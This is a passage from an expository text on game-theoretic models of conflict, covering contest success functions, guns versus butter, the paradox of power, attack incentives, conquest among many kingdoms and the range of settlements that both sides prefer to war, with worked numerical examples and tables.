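Biologists have met the same problem with the ratio form. *Suppression of Social Conflict and Evolutionary Transitions to Cooperation* (Cant 2012) lists fourteen ratio-form models of conflict among genes, animals and groups of animals. They cover rivalries over food, territory, parental care and reproduction. When both sides can adjust their efforts, such models always predict costly conflict wherever interests differ. Yet many animal societies show little open fighting even though they have plenty to fight over. Cant argues that choosing the ratio form ruled out this kind of peace from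 the start.

He suggests matching the formula to how the animals compete. If two females lay eggs in a shared nest and their young then scramble for food, each female's success depends on her share of the eggs, and the ratio form fits. The difference form fits better if the females instead kill each other's young, since a female that kills none may still have surviving offspring when her rival cannot always tell whose young are whose.

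In Cant's own difference-form model, fighting also shrinks the prize, as when quarrelling nestmates raise fewer young between them. Effort x by one animal and y by the other reduces the prize from V to V(1 − x − y). If both are at peace, a little effort by one of them raises its share at the rate k/4, which is worth kV/4. But it also reduces the prize at the rate V, and the animal bears half of that loss, V/2. If effort has no other cost, peace is stable when k is below 2. This limit does not depend on V, because a richer prize offers more to gain but fighting also destroys more of it. Peace is easier to sustain among relatives. For full siblings, which share half their genes by descent, the limit rises to 6.

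A difference in strength also reduces the effort that goes into conflict in this model, because the stronger animal can easily suppress the weaker. Cant cites evidence that fights among paper wasps, cleaner fish and some other species are more intense between animals of similar size. This evidence fits the prediction, but it would also fit a ratio-form model in which unequal rivals spend less.

Like the difference form, the variant of the ratio form that adds a constant to each party's strength can make peace possible. If strength equals effort plus a and m is 1, the first unit of arms against an unarmed rival is worth V/(4a), so neither party arms for a prize of 4a or less. If a is 25, for example, neither arms for a prize of 100. The crucial assumption is how much a party gains from its first few weapons when its rival has none. Records of battles between two armies provide little evidence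 about that gain, since both sides were armed.

### When one side wants the prize more

Under the ratio form, unequal valuations do not stop either party from arming, but they do reduce the total. Let the prize be worth V₁ to party 1 and V₂ to party 2. The earlier steps now give G₁ = mp₁p₂V₁ and G₂ = mp₁p₂V₂, so the parties' spending is in the same proportion as their valuations. When m is 1, party 1's chance of winning is therefore V₁/(V₁ + V₂), and total spending is

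G₁ + G₂ = V₁V₂ / (V₁ + V₂).

If the prize is worth 100 to both parties, they spend 50 in total. If it is worth 100 to party 1 and 25 to party 2, they spend 20. Party 1 spends 16, wins 80 per cent of the time and has an expected net gain of 64. Party 2 spends 4 and has an expected net gain of 1.

Total spending falls from 50 to 20 partly because party 2 now has less to gain. But unequal valuations reduce spending even when their average stays the same. With valuations of 150 and 50, total spending is 37.5. The party with the higher valuation is likely to win anyway, so more arms would improve its chance only slightly, and the other party has little reason to catch up.

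Party 1 spends 16 whether its rival values the prize at 25 or at 400. It spends the most, 25, when its rival values the prize as much as it does. A party's spending is therefore a poor guide to how much it values the prize.

Unequal prices have similar effects. Suppose both parties value the prize at 100, but party 2 pays four times as much for each weapon. As before, party 1 buys 16 units, party 2 buys 4, and party 1 wins 80 per cent of the time. But party 2's 4 units now cost it 16, so the two parties spend the same amount despite their different chances of winning. A change in the price of weapons shifts the balance of power unless it affects both sides equally.

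### Guns and butter

In every model so far except Cant's, the parties' actions could not change the prize. In many disputes, though, the parties fight over what they produce, and each person who makes or carries weapons is one fewer to grow food. Economists call this choice between arming and producing "guns versus butter."

In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version, party i starts with resources Rᵢ, turns Gᵢ of them into guns and uses the rest to produce butter. All the butter goes into a common pool, B, and the winner takes the pool. If each unit of resources makes either one gun or one unit of butter,

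B = R₁ + R₂ − G₁ − G₂,

and party 1 expects p₁B. One more gun raises party 1's chance of winning at the same rate as before, which is worth mp₁p₂B/G₁. The gun also removes one unit of butter from the pool, but party 1 only misses that unit if it wins, so the expected cost is p₁ and not 1. Setting the two equal gives G₁ = mp₂B, and for party 2 the result is G₂ = mp₁B. These conditions hold only if the parties buy the same number of guns, and solving them gives

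G₁ = G₂ = (m / (m + 1)) × (R₁ + R₂)/2.

If each party has resources of 100 and m is 1, each turns 50 into guns. The pool then contains 100 units of butter, and each party expects to get 50. If neither had made guns, each would have expected 100. When m is 0.5, each party turns a third of its resources into guns and expects about 67 units of butter.

No country spends half of its resources on its armed forces. According to Skaperdas and Vaidya, military spending was about 2.3 per cent of world output in 2023, and even Saudi Arabia has spent only around 7 per cent of its output. The guns-and-butter model gives such high figures mainly because everything the parties produce can be seized. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's oil model, part of the land is secure, and the groups' spending on guns falls in proportion to that part's share of the total. The basic version therefore suits a lawless frontier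 better than a modern state whose neighbours dispute a border province.

### Why the less productive side can win more often

Suppose that party 1 makes β₁ units of butter from each unit of resources and party 2 makes β₂, while both are equally good at making guns. A gun then costs party 1 β₁ units of butter and costs party 2 β₂. The steps above now lead to

G₂ / G₁ = (β₁ / β₂)^(1/(m + 1)).

The party that is worse at making butter makes more guns, because it gives up less butter for each one. Suppose each party has resources of 100, m is 1, and party 1 is four times as productive at making butter. If property were secure, party 1 would have 400 units of butter and party 2 would have 100. In the contest, party 1 makes about 42 guns and party 2 about 83. Together they produce 250 units of butter, and party 2 has a two-in-three chance of winning it. Party 2 therefore expects 167 units and party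 1 expects 83, although party 1 makes over 90 per cent of the butter.

In ordinary economic theory, people earn more when they produce more. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think the reverse result helps explain why kings, lords and knights, whose wealth came from their command of violence, were rich for so much of history. The result holds for many other contest success functions and production methods. But it requires the more productive party's advantage in making butter to be larger than any advantage it has in making guns. A party that is four times as good at butter and twice as good at guns gives up twice as much butter for each gun as its rival, so it arms less. If it is four times as good at both, both parties give up the same amount of butter for each gun, and it is in the same position as a party with four times the resources.

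### The paradox of power

The two parties' resources enter the formula for guns only as an average. If party 1 has 140 and party 2 has 60, each makes 50 guns, just as it would if both had 100, and they have the same chance of winning. This is because all the butter goes into one pool and a party has no special claim to what it produced, so both parties weigh the same gain in their chances against the same loss of butter. But 50 guns take 83 per cent of the poorer party's resources, compared with 36 per cent of the richer party's.

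*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) describes how poorer contenders tend to improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to put more of their resources into fighting. In the strong form of the paradox, both parties end up with the same amount, while in the weak form the gap only narrows. Hirshleifer thought the paradox could explain why politics often redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

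The table shows how the result depends on the parties' resources and on m.

| Resources | m | Guns | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 and 60 | 0.5 | 33 and 33 | 67 and 67 |
| 140 and 60 | 1 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 190 and 10 | 1 | 35 and 10 | 121 and 35 |
| 190 and 10 | 4 | 23 and 10 | 161 and 6 |

A poorer party can catch up with a richer rival and still lose from conflict. In the second row, it draws level but expects only 50, when it could have produced 60 if property had been secure. It gains in absolute terms in the first row, where a lower m keeps spending on arms low.

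The strong form also requires the poorer party to have enough resources to match its rival's guns. Under Garfinkel and Skaperdas's condition, it must hold more than m/(m + 2) of what the richer party holds, or one third when m is 1. A party with 10 against 190 falls far short, so it turns everything it has into guns and still has fewer than its rival. When m is 1, the richer party nevertheless loses ground, starting with 19 times as much as the poorer party and ending with about 3.5 times as much. When m is 4, it ends with 28 times as much, so the paradox disappears. This agrees with Hirshleifer's finding that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough.

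The strong form also assumes that the parties are risk-neutral and that their resources and goods don't complement each other. Land and labour are complements, for example, because extra land is worth little to a party with nobody to farm it. If either assumption fails, the richer party generally makes more guns and wins more often. Real wars also involve weapons that small states can't buy in any quantity, which makes it harder for a poor country to match a rich one by devoting more of its resources to arms.

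In these models, the parties arm and then either fight or divide the pool. How much they would arm if they expected to settle depends on how they would share what they save by not fighting. Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, added a decision these models leave out, which is whether to attack. His two states repeatedly make that decision and choose how much to spend on their armed forces, and he found conditions under which both keep arming and neither ever attacks.

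## Comparing an attack with keeping what one has

The decision to attack is easiest to study when the parties don't have to choose how much to arm. Suppose two parties each hold some resources and use all of them in any fight, and the winner takes both holdings. Each party also loses c if they fight. Unlike the arms in the earlier models, these resources survive the fight, so they are both the weapons and the prize. A kingdom's land works roughly this way, because it feeds the army that defends it and can feed a conqueror's army afterward.

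### When power exceeds possessions

Let V be the sum of the two holdings, s the share that party 1 holds and p its chance of winning. Party 1 has sV if it keeps the peace and expects pV − c if it attacks. It gains by attacking if pV − c > sV, which is the same as

V(p − s) > c.

The difference p − s is the mismatch between a party's power and its possessions. Cost deters an attack only if it is at least as large as this mismatch multiplied by the prize. In the opening dispute over 100, the poorer party held 20 and won half the time, so its mismatch was 0.3. Attacking gained it 30 on average before costs, so a cost of 20 was too low to deter it.

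Party 2 holds the rest and wins whenever party 1 loses, so it gains by attacking if V(s − p) > c. Since p − s and s − p cannot both be positive, at most one of the parties wants to attack. This holds only if the parties agree about p and p does not depend on who attacks.

### Eighty against twenty

Under the ratio form, the holdings themselves determine the chance of winning:

p = s^m / (s^m + (1 − s)^m).

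The table applies this to holdings of 80 and 20. The values of m are illustrations, not estimates for any real dispute.

| m | Rich party wins | Who may attack | Attacks if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | The poor party | 13.3 |
| 1 | 80.0% | Neither | – |
| 2 | 94.1% | The rich party | 14.1 |

When m is 1, each party's chance of winning equals its share of the resources, whatever that share is, so any positive cost deters both. When m is 2, the rich party's chance of winning is greater than its share of the resources, so it can expect to take more than it risks. When m is 0.5, a poor party with a fifth of the resources wins a third of the time.

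Even a rich party that was certain to win could gain only the 20 that its rival holds. The poor party gains most when effort hardly affects who wins and its chance of winning is close to one half, which makes an attack worth nearly 30. A cost of 30 therefore deters both parties whatever the value of m.

The gain also depends on how unequal the parties are. The next table shows the cost below which one of them attacks when they hold a total of 100.

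| Holdings | Poor party attacks, m = 0.5 | Rich party attacks, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 and 40 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| 80 and 20 | 13.3 | 14.1 |
| 90 and 10 | 15.0 | 8.8 |
| 99 and 1 | 8.1 | 1.0 |

When m is 2, a rich party gains little by attacking a near-equal, who might win, or a very poor neighbour, who has almost nothing to take. When m is 0.5, a party that holds 1 still has more reason to attack than one that holds 40 does.

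It seems hard to tell from the battle records which party is more likely to attack. If Hwang's estimate of m for seventeenth-century battles, 0.70, also applied to a whole war, the poor party with 20 would win 27 per cent of the time and would attack at any cost below about 7.5. But if the first side to win three such battles won the war, and neither side's strength changed between battles, the rich party would win the war 87 per cent of the time. Only the rich party would then have a reason to attack, at any cost below about 6.9.

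### Bigger prizes and more destructive wars

When m is 2, a fixed cost of 20 deters the rich party at 80 against 20, because an attack gains it only 14.1. If both parties become ten times as rich, their shares and odds stay the same, but an attack at 800 against 200 gains the rich party 141, which is well above the cost of 20. At these shares, that cost no longer deters an attack once the two holdings together exceed about 142. So if the cost of fighting stays the same, economic growth can lead to war without changing the balance of power.

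The cost may instead grow with the prize. If war destroys a fraction d of everything, an attacker expects p(1 − d)V, and it attacks if p(1 − d) > s, or

d < 1 − s/p.

V cancels out, so the size of the total doesn't affect the decision. When m is 2 and the rich party holds 80 per cent of the total, it attacks if war destroys less than 15 per cent of the total, whether that total is 100 or 1,000.

Destruction deters a poor attacker much less than a rich one. The fixed costs that deterred the two attackers were nearly the same, at 14.1 for the rich party and 13.3 for the poor one. But with m at 0.5, the poor party attacks unless war destroys at least 40 per cent of the pool. It gives up 20 for a one-in-three chance of the whole pool, and that chance is worth more than 20 until the pool shrinks to 60. Destruction reduces only what the winner collects, and the poor party usually loses. At the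 same m, a party with 1 against 99 would attack unless war destroyed about 89 per cent of the total. A party that already holds half or more cannot gain from a war that destroys half.

Many models hide the effect of scale. Baliga and Sjöström, for example, set the size of the prize at 1, so a low cost of fighting in their model can mean either that war costs little or that the prize is valuable.

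Under the difference form, scale matters even when fighting costs nothing. With k at 0.02, a rich party with 80 against 20 wins about 77 per cent of the time, slightly less than its 80 per cent share, so the poor party is the one that may attack. At 800 against 200, the lead is ten times as large, so the rich party wins almost every time and has 200 to gain by attacking.

Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017) point out in *The Strategy of Conquest* that aversion to risk works like a further cost of conflict. It can affect the two parties differently. Suppose each party values an amount at its square root, so that 100 is worth 10. When m is 0.5, the poor party values its one-in-three chance of winning the pool of 100 at 3.3 and the 20 it already holds at 4.5, so it stays at peace even if fighting is free. When m is 2, the rich party values an attack at 9.4 and the 80 it holds at 8.9, so it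 still attacks if the cost is low enough.

### When it matters who strikes first

A defender's advantage makes peace more secure. If the formula gives the defender a weight of 0.6 and m is 1, the rich party wins 73 per cent of the time when it attacks and the poor party 14 per cent. Each figure is less than the share that party already holds, so neither would attack even if fighting cost nothing. With the same weight and m equal to 2, the rich party's gain from attacking falls from 14.1 to 11.4, and the defender's weight would have to reach 0.8 to remove it.

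An advantage for whoever strikes first does the opposite, and it can make both parties want to attack. If two equals hold 50 each and whoever strikes first wins 60 per cent of the time, each has 10 to gain and attacks if c is below 10. For parties of any size, let a₁ and a₂ be their chances of winning when they strike first. Adding their two tests together shows that both can want to attack only if

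V(a₁ + a₂ − 1) > 2c.

A higher cost removes this temptation but not the danger. The table shows what one of the two equal parties expects if c is 20. If both attack at once, each is equally likely to strike first, as Baliga and Sjöström assume.

| | The other waits | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **First party waits** | 50 | 20 |
| **First party attacks** | 40 | 30 |

Each party does best to do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is to wait or to attack. Both peace and war are therefore equilibria, although both parties prefer peace. Raising c would not change the choice of a party that expects an attack, because it bears the cost of war whether it attacks or waits, and attacking still leaves it 10 better off.

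Baliga and Sjöström show how a small doubt about the rival can then make war certain. In their model, attacking carries an additional cost that varies between parties, and each party knows only its own. Suppose striking first raises a party's chance of beating an equal rival from 50 to 70 per cent, war costs each side 10, and the private cost is equally likely to be any amount from 9 to 19.5. Fewer than one party in ten then has a private cost below 10, and such a party attacks even a rival that is sure to wait.

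But a party whose private cost is slightly above 10 might face such a rival, and that risk is enough to make it attack too. This raises the chance of an attack to about 19 per cent, which makes attacking worthwhile at somewhat higher private costs, and so on until every party attacks, whatever its private cost. War is then certain, although more than 90 per cent of parties would have left a peaceful rival alone. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people must suspect everyone because they cannot tell the wicked from the righteous.

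The trap depends on nobody being too reluctant to attack. If private costs ranged from 9 to 30 instead, nearly half of parties would wait even if they were sure of being attacked. The chain of reasoning would therefore stop early, and each party would attack only about 9 per cent of the time. Real cases are also hard to identify. Writers often cite the hurried mobilizations of 1914, but the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany wanted to expand. If so, fear was not its main reason for fighting.

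### Does equal power keep the peace?

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distribution of power is safest. The balance-of-power school holds that equal power restrains every state. The preponderance school holds that unequal power is safer, because the strong can get what they want without fighting and the weak would be foolish to resist. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, observes that each school emphasizes one of two opposing effects. As a state becomes weaker, it is more willing to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more.

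Powell weighs these effects in a model of two states that bargain over territory and can attack at any point. He calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight than live with the existing division, which for a risk-neutral state is the same as the attack test. If the states know each other's costs, the satisfied state offers its rival just enough to prevent an attack. War happens only because the satisfied state does not know its rival's cost and sometimes offers too little.

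In Powell's main example, each state's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to the value of the whole territory. The probability of war is then

|p − s| − |p − s|²

for a mismatch of up to one half, and 25 per cent for anything larger. If the satisfied state never offered anything, war would break out whenever the dissatisfied state's cost was below its mismatch, which has probability |p − s|. The squared term is the reduction that comes from the offers. A mismatch of 0.1 gives a 9 per cent chance of war and a mismatch of 0.3 gives 21 per cent.

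War is therefore least likely when the division of territory matches the division of power. Two equally strong states are at peace if each has half the territory, but not necessarily if one has 80 per cent of it. A state that would win 80 per cent of the time has no reason to attack if it already holds 80 per cent of the territory. The 25 per cent ceiling comes from the assumed range of costs, but war is least likely at p = s whenever the states are risk-neutral or risk-averse. If there is no first-strike advantage, neither side gains by attacking, so such a division needs no treaty to protect it.

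The result depends on how the states bargain. In an earlier model by Fearon, one state presents the other with a fait accompli, and the probability of war does not vary with the distribution of power. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman found that dissatisfaction was unrelated to war in a model where domestic politics fixes each state's demands in advance.

Statistical studies disagree about whether equal power between states makes war less likely. Siverson and Tennefoss found that it did, while Kim and Moul each found the reverse. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found equality safer in the nineteenth century and more dangerous in the twentieth. Others found no significant relationship. Powell suggests that the results conflict because these studies generally measured power without accounting for who held what. If power and possessions are correlated, omitting possessions biases the estimates. His explanation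 is plausible but hard to test, because testing it requires measuring how much each state values the existing division, and Powell did not have a satisfactory way to do this.

When power comes from holdings, as in the 80-against-20 example, equal holdings give equal chances, so equality is always safe unless striking first brings an advantage. The effect of inequality depends on m. When m is 2, the rich party has little to gain at either extreme. This resembles a pattern in Mansfield's data, where war was least likely when power was either evenly divided or very unequal. When m is 0.5, the poor party has a reason to attack even when the inequality is extreme.

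### Conquest among many parties

With more than two parties, the winner of one fight can use what it has captured in the next. Dziubiński and colleagues study this in a model of kingdoms on a map. In each round, a randomly chosen ruler may stay at peace or attack a chain of neighbours one after another. Rulers commit all their resources to every fight, and the winner takes the loser's resources, land and borders. If the chosen ruler stays at peace, the others get the same choice in random order, and the game ends when nobody wants to attack. In the basic version, fighting uses up no resources.

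Dziubiński and colleagues call a contest rich-rewarding if the richer of two parties always gains on average by fighting, and poor-rewarding if the poorer one does. Suppose party 1 is the richer. In the additive form, where f turns resources into strength, it gains if

f(R₁) / (f(R₁) + f(R₂)) > R₁ / (R₁ + R₂),

which simplifies to f(R₁)/R₁ > f(R₂)/R₂. A contest is therefore rich-rewarding if strength per unit of resources rises with size, and poor-rewarding if it falls. The ratio form is rich-rewarding when m is above 1 and poor-rewarding when m is below 1. The difference form with k at 0.02 is neither, since it favours the poorer of two parties that both hold less than 50 and the richer of two that both hold more.

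The type of contest also determines whether attacking or waiting is more likely to succeed. Suppose three rulers hold 40, 30 and 30. The first can attack the other two in turn, or wait until they have fought each other and then fight the winner, who will have 60. If m is 2, attacking succeeds 54 per cent of the time and waiting 31 per cent. If m is 0.5, attacking succeeds 32 per cent of the time and waiting 45 per cent. If m is 1, both succeed 40 per cent of the time.

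In a rich-rewarding world, these differences lead to constant war. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that as long as three or more rulers remain, each attacks a neighbour at the first opportunity, and the fighting continues until one ruler controls everything. This holds for almost any initial resources and any map on which each kingdom can be reached from every other. The richest ruler can always find an order of attack in which he is stronger than each opponent he meets, so he gains at every step and has no reason to delay. The others attack too because they know that an attack is coming and that their rivals will only grow.

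Even a ruler who fails the two-party test attacks. Suppose three neighbouring rulers hold 55, 25 and 20, and m is 2. The poorest does best to attack the ruler with 25 and then the one with 55, which leaves him with 15.6 on average, less than the 20 he has now. But he cannot count on keeping the 20, so he has to compare attacking now with fighting later on worse terms. If the richest ruler attacks him first, he can expect 10.5, and if the other two fight each other before he faces the winner, he can expect 5.9.

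A ruler's location matters as well as his wealth. In this model, a ruler is weak if every order of attack makes him fight, at some point, someone richer than he is by then. As m grows, a weak ruler's chance of conquering everyone approaches zero. Fewer borders generally mean more weak rulers, because a small kingdom has fewer routes to grow. In one set of ten kingdoms, two rulers were weak when every kingdom bordered every other, and four were weak when there were only nine borders.

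Dziubiński and colleagues assumed that rivals stand still while one ruler carries out a whole chain of attacks. Because this assumption might drive the result, they also studied a version that allows only one attack per turn. For this version, they proved that war continues to the end when exactly one ruler is strong. They had no proof for several strong rulers, but every ruler chose to fight in all 200,000 random examples they computed. The main change was that the richest ruler gained most from single attacks, whereas chains of attacks tended to move resources from the richest and poorest kingdoms towards those in the middle.

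Peace is possible in a poor-rewarding world, even though a poorer ruler always gains by fighting a single richer one. He would rather let his rivals fight first, and he may fear that one attack will start a series of wars that he has to fight to the end. This fear can keep everyone at peace, unless one kingdom is so rich that all the others want to fight for it. In computed examples with m at 0.05 and 0.8, peace was more common when the kingdoms had similar resources.

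Hirshleifer showed in 1995 that several independent parties could survive only when m was below 1. Dziubiński and colleagues add a map and rulers who think several wars ahead, but they could not find clear evidence about which kind of contest describes real wars. In the published article, Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2021) consider the pattern of constant war and accelerating conquest consistent with the rise of the First Chinese Empire. A single case that ended in an empire is weak support for a model that predicts an empire in most circumstances.

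### Buffers, alliances and the price of conquest

When war destroys part of the resources, a contest that rewards the richer party no longer has to end in conquest. If m is 2 and war destroys 10 per cent of the total, the richer of two parties gains by attacking only if it holds between about 56 and 89 per cent. With a smaller share it runs too great a risk of losing, and with a larger one the rival has too little left to make up for the damage. If war destroys more than about 17 per cent, the richer party never attacks at this value of m.

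A kingdom too poor to be worth conquering can prevent war between the larger kingdoms on either side of it. In an example by Dziubiński and colleagues, a third kingdom lies between two with resources of 10 and 9, m is 16, and war destroys 20 per cent of the resources involved. Nobody attacks if the middle kingdom has less than 1.79, but war breaks out if it has more, up to 10. War would also break out if the two outer kingdoms shared a border, because the one with 10 would attack the one with 9.

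In a poor-rewarding world, higher losses from fighting can cause a war that would not have happened if losses were lower. When fear of a long series of wars keeps the peace, a ruler may attack once losses are so high that no one would fight the later wars.

Alliances provide another restraint. If all the other rulers can pool their resources to defend whoever is attacked, and m is large, only a ruler with more than half of all resources can conquer the rest. But allies may have to be neighbours to help each other. Suppose nine kingdoms lie in a line, and the middle one has 5 units of resources while each of the others has 1. The four kingdoms on each side can pool only 4 units, so the middle ruler can defeat one side and then the other with less than 40 per cent of the total.

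### Fighters among cooperators

The parties in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simply copy whoever is doing well, the opposite extreme from rulers who think several wars ahead. The model places 10,000 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours. One third start as cooperators, who produce 1 each when they meet one another. Another third start as defectors, who gain between 1 and 2 from a cooperator and leave it with nothing. The rest start as fighters, who produce nothing and force every neighbour into a contest.

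Each side in a contest stakes part of its resources, the ratio form sets each side's chance of winning, and the winner takes the loser's stake. All agents lose 10 per cent of their resources every round and tend to copy a richer neighbour's strategy.

Fighters survived only when m was below about 0.6 and agents staked enough of their resources. They died out at higher values of m, including 1.5, 2.5 and 5, which reward the rich. With m at 0.45, the stakes had to reach about 40 per cent of an agent's resources. Fighters then lived alongside cooperators and often eliminated the defectors, even where defectors would have spread in a population without fighters. Larger stakes helped fighters only up to a point. In one case they made up more than 40 per cent of the population when agents staked about 80 per cent of their resources, and a smaller share when agents staked more.

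This looks like the reverse of the conquest model, where contests that favoured the richer side produced endless war. The models differ in who can start a fight. Cooperators were usually richer than fighters, so they were likely to win when m was high, but the rules never let them attack. By the test V(p − s) > c, a rich cooperator would have had a reason to attack its poorer neighbours whenever m was above 1 and c was small enough.

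The test also helps explain why fighters did badly even at some values of m below 1. At any such value, a poor fighter gains on average from a contest with a larger stake. But it gives up what it could have earned by cooperating, so its neighbours have a reason to copy it only if its winnings exceed that income.

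## Checking whether a settlement exists that both prefer

A party that would gain by attacking may still prefer a different division of the prize to a fight. Fearon proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, at least one deal is better for both sides than war. Many scholars once thought that rational states could reach a deadlock in which no such deal existed.

### The settlement range

Suppose two risk-neutral parties can divide a prize worth V in any proportion, and let x be party 1's share. If they fight, party 1 wins with probability p, and the fight costs the parties c₁ and c₂. Party 1 expects pV − c₁ from fighting, so it prefers a settlement if xV is greater than that. Dividing by V gives

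x > p − c₁/V.

Party 2 expects (1 − p)V − c₂ from fighting and gets (1 − x)V from a settlement, so it prefers to settle if

x < p + c₂/V.

Every share between these limits is better for both parties than fighting. These shares make up the settlement range, which has a width of

(c₁ + c₂)/V.

The table gives the range for several disputes.

| p | c₁ | c₂ | V | Party 1's share in the settlement range |
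|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 60% to 80% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 69% to 71% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 85% to 100% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 65% to 95% |

A larger prize leaves the width of the range unchanged but makes it a smaller share of the total. With a prize of 100, party 1 can receive anything from 60 to 80, and with a prize of 1,000, anything from 690 to 710. Both ranges cover 20 units, which is what the parties together save by not fighting.

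An imbalance of power shifts the range of settlements that both parties prefer to fighting, but doesn't eliminate it. When p is 0.95, party 2 expects to lose 5 on average by fighting, so it would rather give up the whole prize than fight. If one party would lose more from a fight than the other, the range extends to include settlements that are worse for that party. In the last row, party 2 would accept as little as 5 per cent of the prize to avoid losing 25.

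If war instead destroys a fraction d of the prize, the range runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d. Its width is d, whatever the size of the prize. When p is 0.7 and war destroys a fifth of the prize, both parties prefer a settlement that gives party 1 between 56 and 76 per cent.

The attack test in the previous section checks whether the existing division lies in this range. In the opening dispute over 100, each party had an even chance of winning and a cost of 20, so the range ran from 30 to 70. The poorer party held only 20, so a transfer of slightly more than 10 would have kept it from attacking. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that in such a model the other party always prefers the smallest sufficient concession to a war, however large that concession is. Here the richer party would keep almost 70, while it could expect only 30 from fighting. The difference is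 almost 40, the sum of both parties' costs, because the poorer party ends up only slightly better off than if it had fought.

One division in the range gives party 1 a share equal to its chance of winning, p. Both parties prefer it to fighting, whatever their costs. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that a mediator could propose it without knowing how much either party fears war, as long as everyone agrees on p.

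### When the parties disagree about their chances

The derivation gave both parties the same estimate of p. If each is sure of winning a prize of 100 and would lose 20 by fighting, each expects 80 from war, and no division gives both of them that much. More generally, let party 1 put its own chance at p and party 2 put its own chance at r. No settlement satisfies both if

V(p + r − 1) ≥ c₁ + c₂.

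If fighting costs each party 10 and the prize is 100, the range of settlements that both prefer disappears when each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If the prize is 1,000, the range disappears at 51 per cent. A more valuable prize therefore makes peace more vulnerable to small errors in these estimates, even though a range always exists when the parties agree on their chances.

Fearon argues that fully rational parties can disagree about p only if they have different information. They should also know that only one value of p can be correct, and so that some settlement would be better for both than fighting, even if they cannot tell which one.

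The derivation also assumes that the parties keep their agreements. When striking first brings a large advantage, at least one party may gain from a surprise attack under every possible division. Powell notes that both would still prefer some agreements to the resulting war if they could trust each other to keep them.

### Risk and complementary resources

If both parties dislike risk, they can both prefer a settlement to war even when war costs nothing. Suppose each values an amount at its square root, and party 1 has a 70 per cent chance of winning a prize of 100. Party 1 then values the war as much as a guaranteed 49, and party 2 values it as much as a guaranteed 9. Both prefer any division that gives party 1 between 49 and 91 to fighting.

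If the parties are risk-loving, there may be no division of the prize that both prefer to war. Suppose the prize is 100 and each party values an amount at its square. An even chance of winning the prize is then worth as much to each as a certain gain of about 71. They cannot both have 71, so no division satisfies both unless war is costly enough. But Powell argues that there are still other agreements that both prefer to war. For example, they could draw lots for the whole prize, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the cost of fighting.

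Complementary resources are another reason to settle. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the example of two countries fighting over land. The winner may take all the disputed land while the loser's people flee to what remains of their own country, leaving the winner short of workers and the loser short of land. A negotiated division can avoid this.

For example, suppose each party has 100 units of labour, the contested land amounts to 100 units, and output is the square root of land times labour. The winner of a war would take all the land and produce 100, while the loser would produce nothing. With a 70 per cent chance of winning, party 1 expects 70 from the war and party 2 expects 30. If they instead divide the land in proportion to their chances, party 1 produces about 84 and party 2 about 55. Both gain even though they are risk-neutral and the war would destroy nothing.

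### Why a settlement does not end arming

Parties that expect to settle still have a reason to arm, because a party that could do better in a war can demand more in negotiations. In the guns-and-butter version of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's two-stage model, the parties arm and then negotiate over all the butter. Fighting would destroy a fraction d of it.

The number of guns the parties make depends on how they expect to divide the butter. Under one rule, each party gets a share equal to its chance of winning a war. An extra gun then raises a party's share by as much as it would raise that chance. Making the gun also leaves less butter to divide, and the party bears the same fraction of that loss as it would in a war. The parties have the same incentive to arm as if they expected to fight. They make just as many guns, so settling saves only what the war would have destroyed.

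Another rule splits the surplus. Each party gets what it could expect from war plus half of what the two save by not fighting, which gives party 1 a share of

(1 − d)p₁ + d/2.

Under this rule, only part of a party's share depends on its guns. If war would destroy half the butter, a gun that raises party 1's chance of winning by two percentage points raises its share by only one. With equal resources of R each, the number of guns per party falls from mR/(m + 1) to

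(1 − d)mR / ((1 − d)m + 1).

The table shows the results when each party has resources of 100 and m is 1. The last three columns give the butter that each party can expect.

| War destroys | Guns each, if they fight or divide by winning chances | Guns each, if they split the surplus | Result of fighting | Result of dividing by winning chances | Result of splitting the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
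| 20% | 50 | 44 | 40 | 50 | 56 |
| 50% | 50 | 33 | 25 | 50 | 67 |
| 90% | 50 | 9 | 5 | 50 | 91 |

Both rules give equal parties half of the butter each, but they lead to very different numbers of guns because arming depends on how much a party's share would rise if it made one more gun than its rival. Even under the second rule, the parties still make some guns unless war would destroy everything.

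One reason to expect parties to split the surplus is that, if they are risk-neutral, all the standard symmetric theories of bargaining lead to that division, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas note. It can also result when the parties take turns making offers. But other rules can reduce arming further. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos compared three rules in a related model and found that splitting the surplus led to the most arming. The least arming occurred under the rule that each party gives up an equal amount compared with the best result it could get.

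Garfinkel and Skaperdas see this as a reason to value norms against making threats, which can make a settlement depend less on what each party could win by force. They do not expect norms to replace guns altogether, because a party may still need force as a last resort. Their model takes the rule of division as given, so it does not explain why a party would accept that rule if it would do better under another.

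### When more arms make war more destructive

In the model above, war destroys a fixed fraction of the butter however many guns there are. But a war between heavily armed parties may do more damage. Chang and Luo, in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* (2017), let the damage increase with the number of weapons and reach the opposite conclusion about arming. When equal parties split the surplus, they make more guns if they expect to settle than if they expect to fight.

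This happens because a party that expects to fight has a reason to arm less, since each extra gun will destroy some of the butter it hopes to win. If the party expects to settle, an extra gun will destroy nothing but will still improve its bargaining position. The fixed-fraction model lacks this effect because an extra gun doesn't increase the fraction that war destroys, and it slightly reduces the butter there is to destroy.

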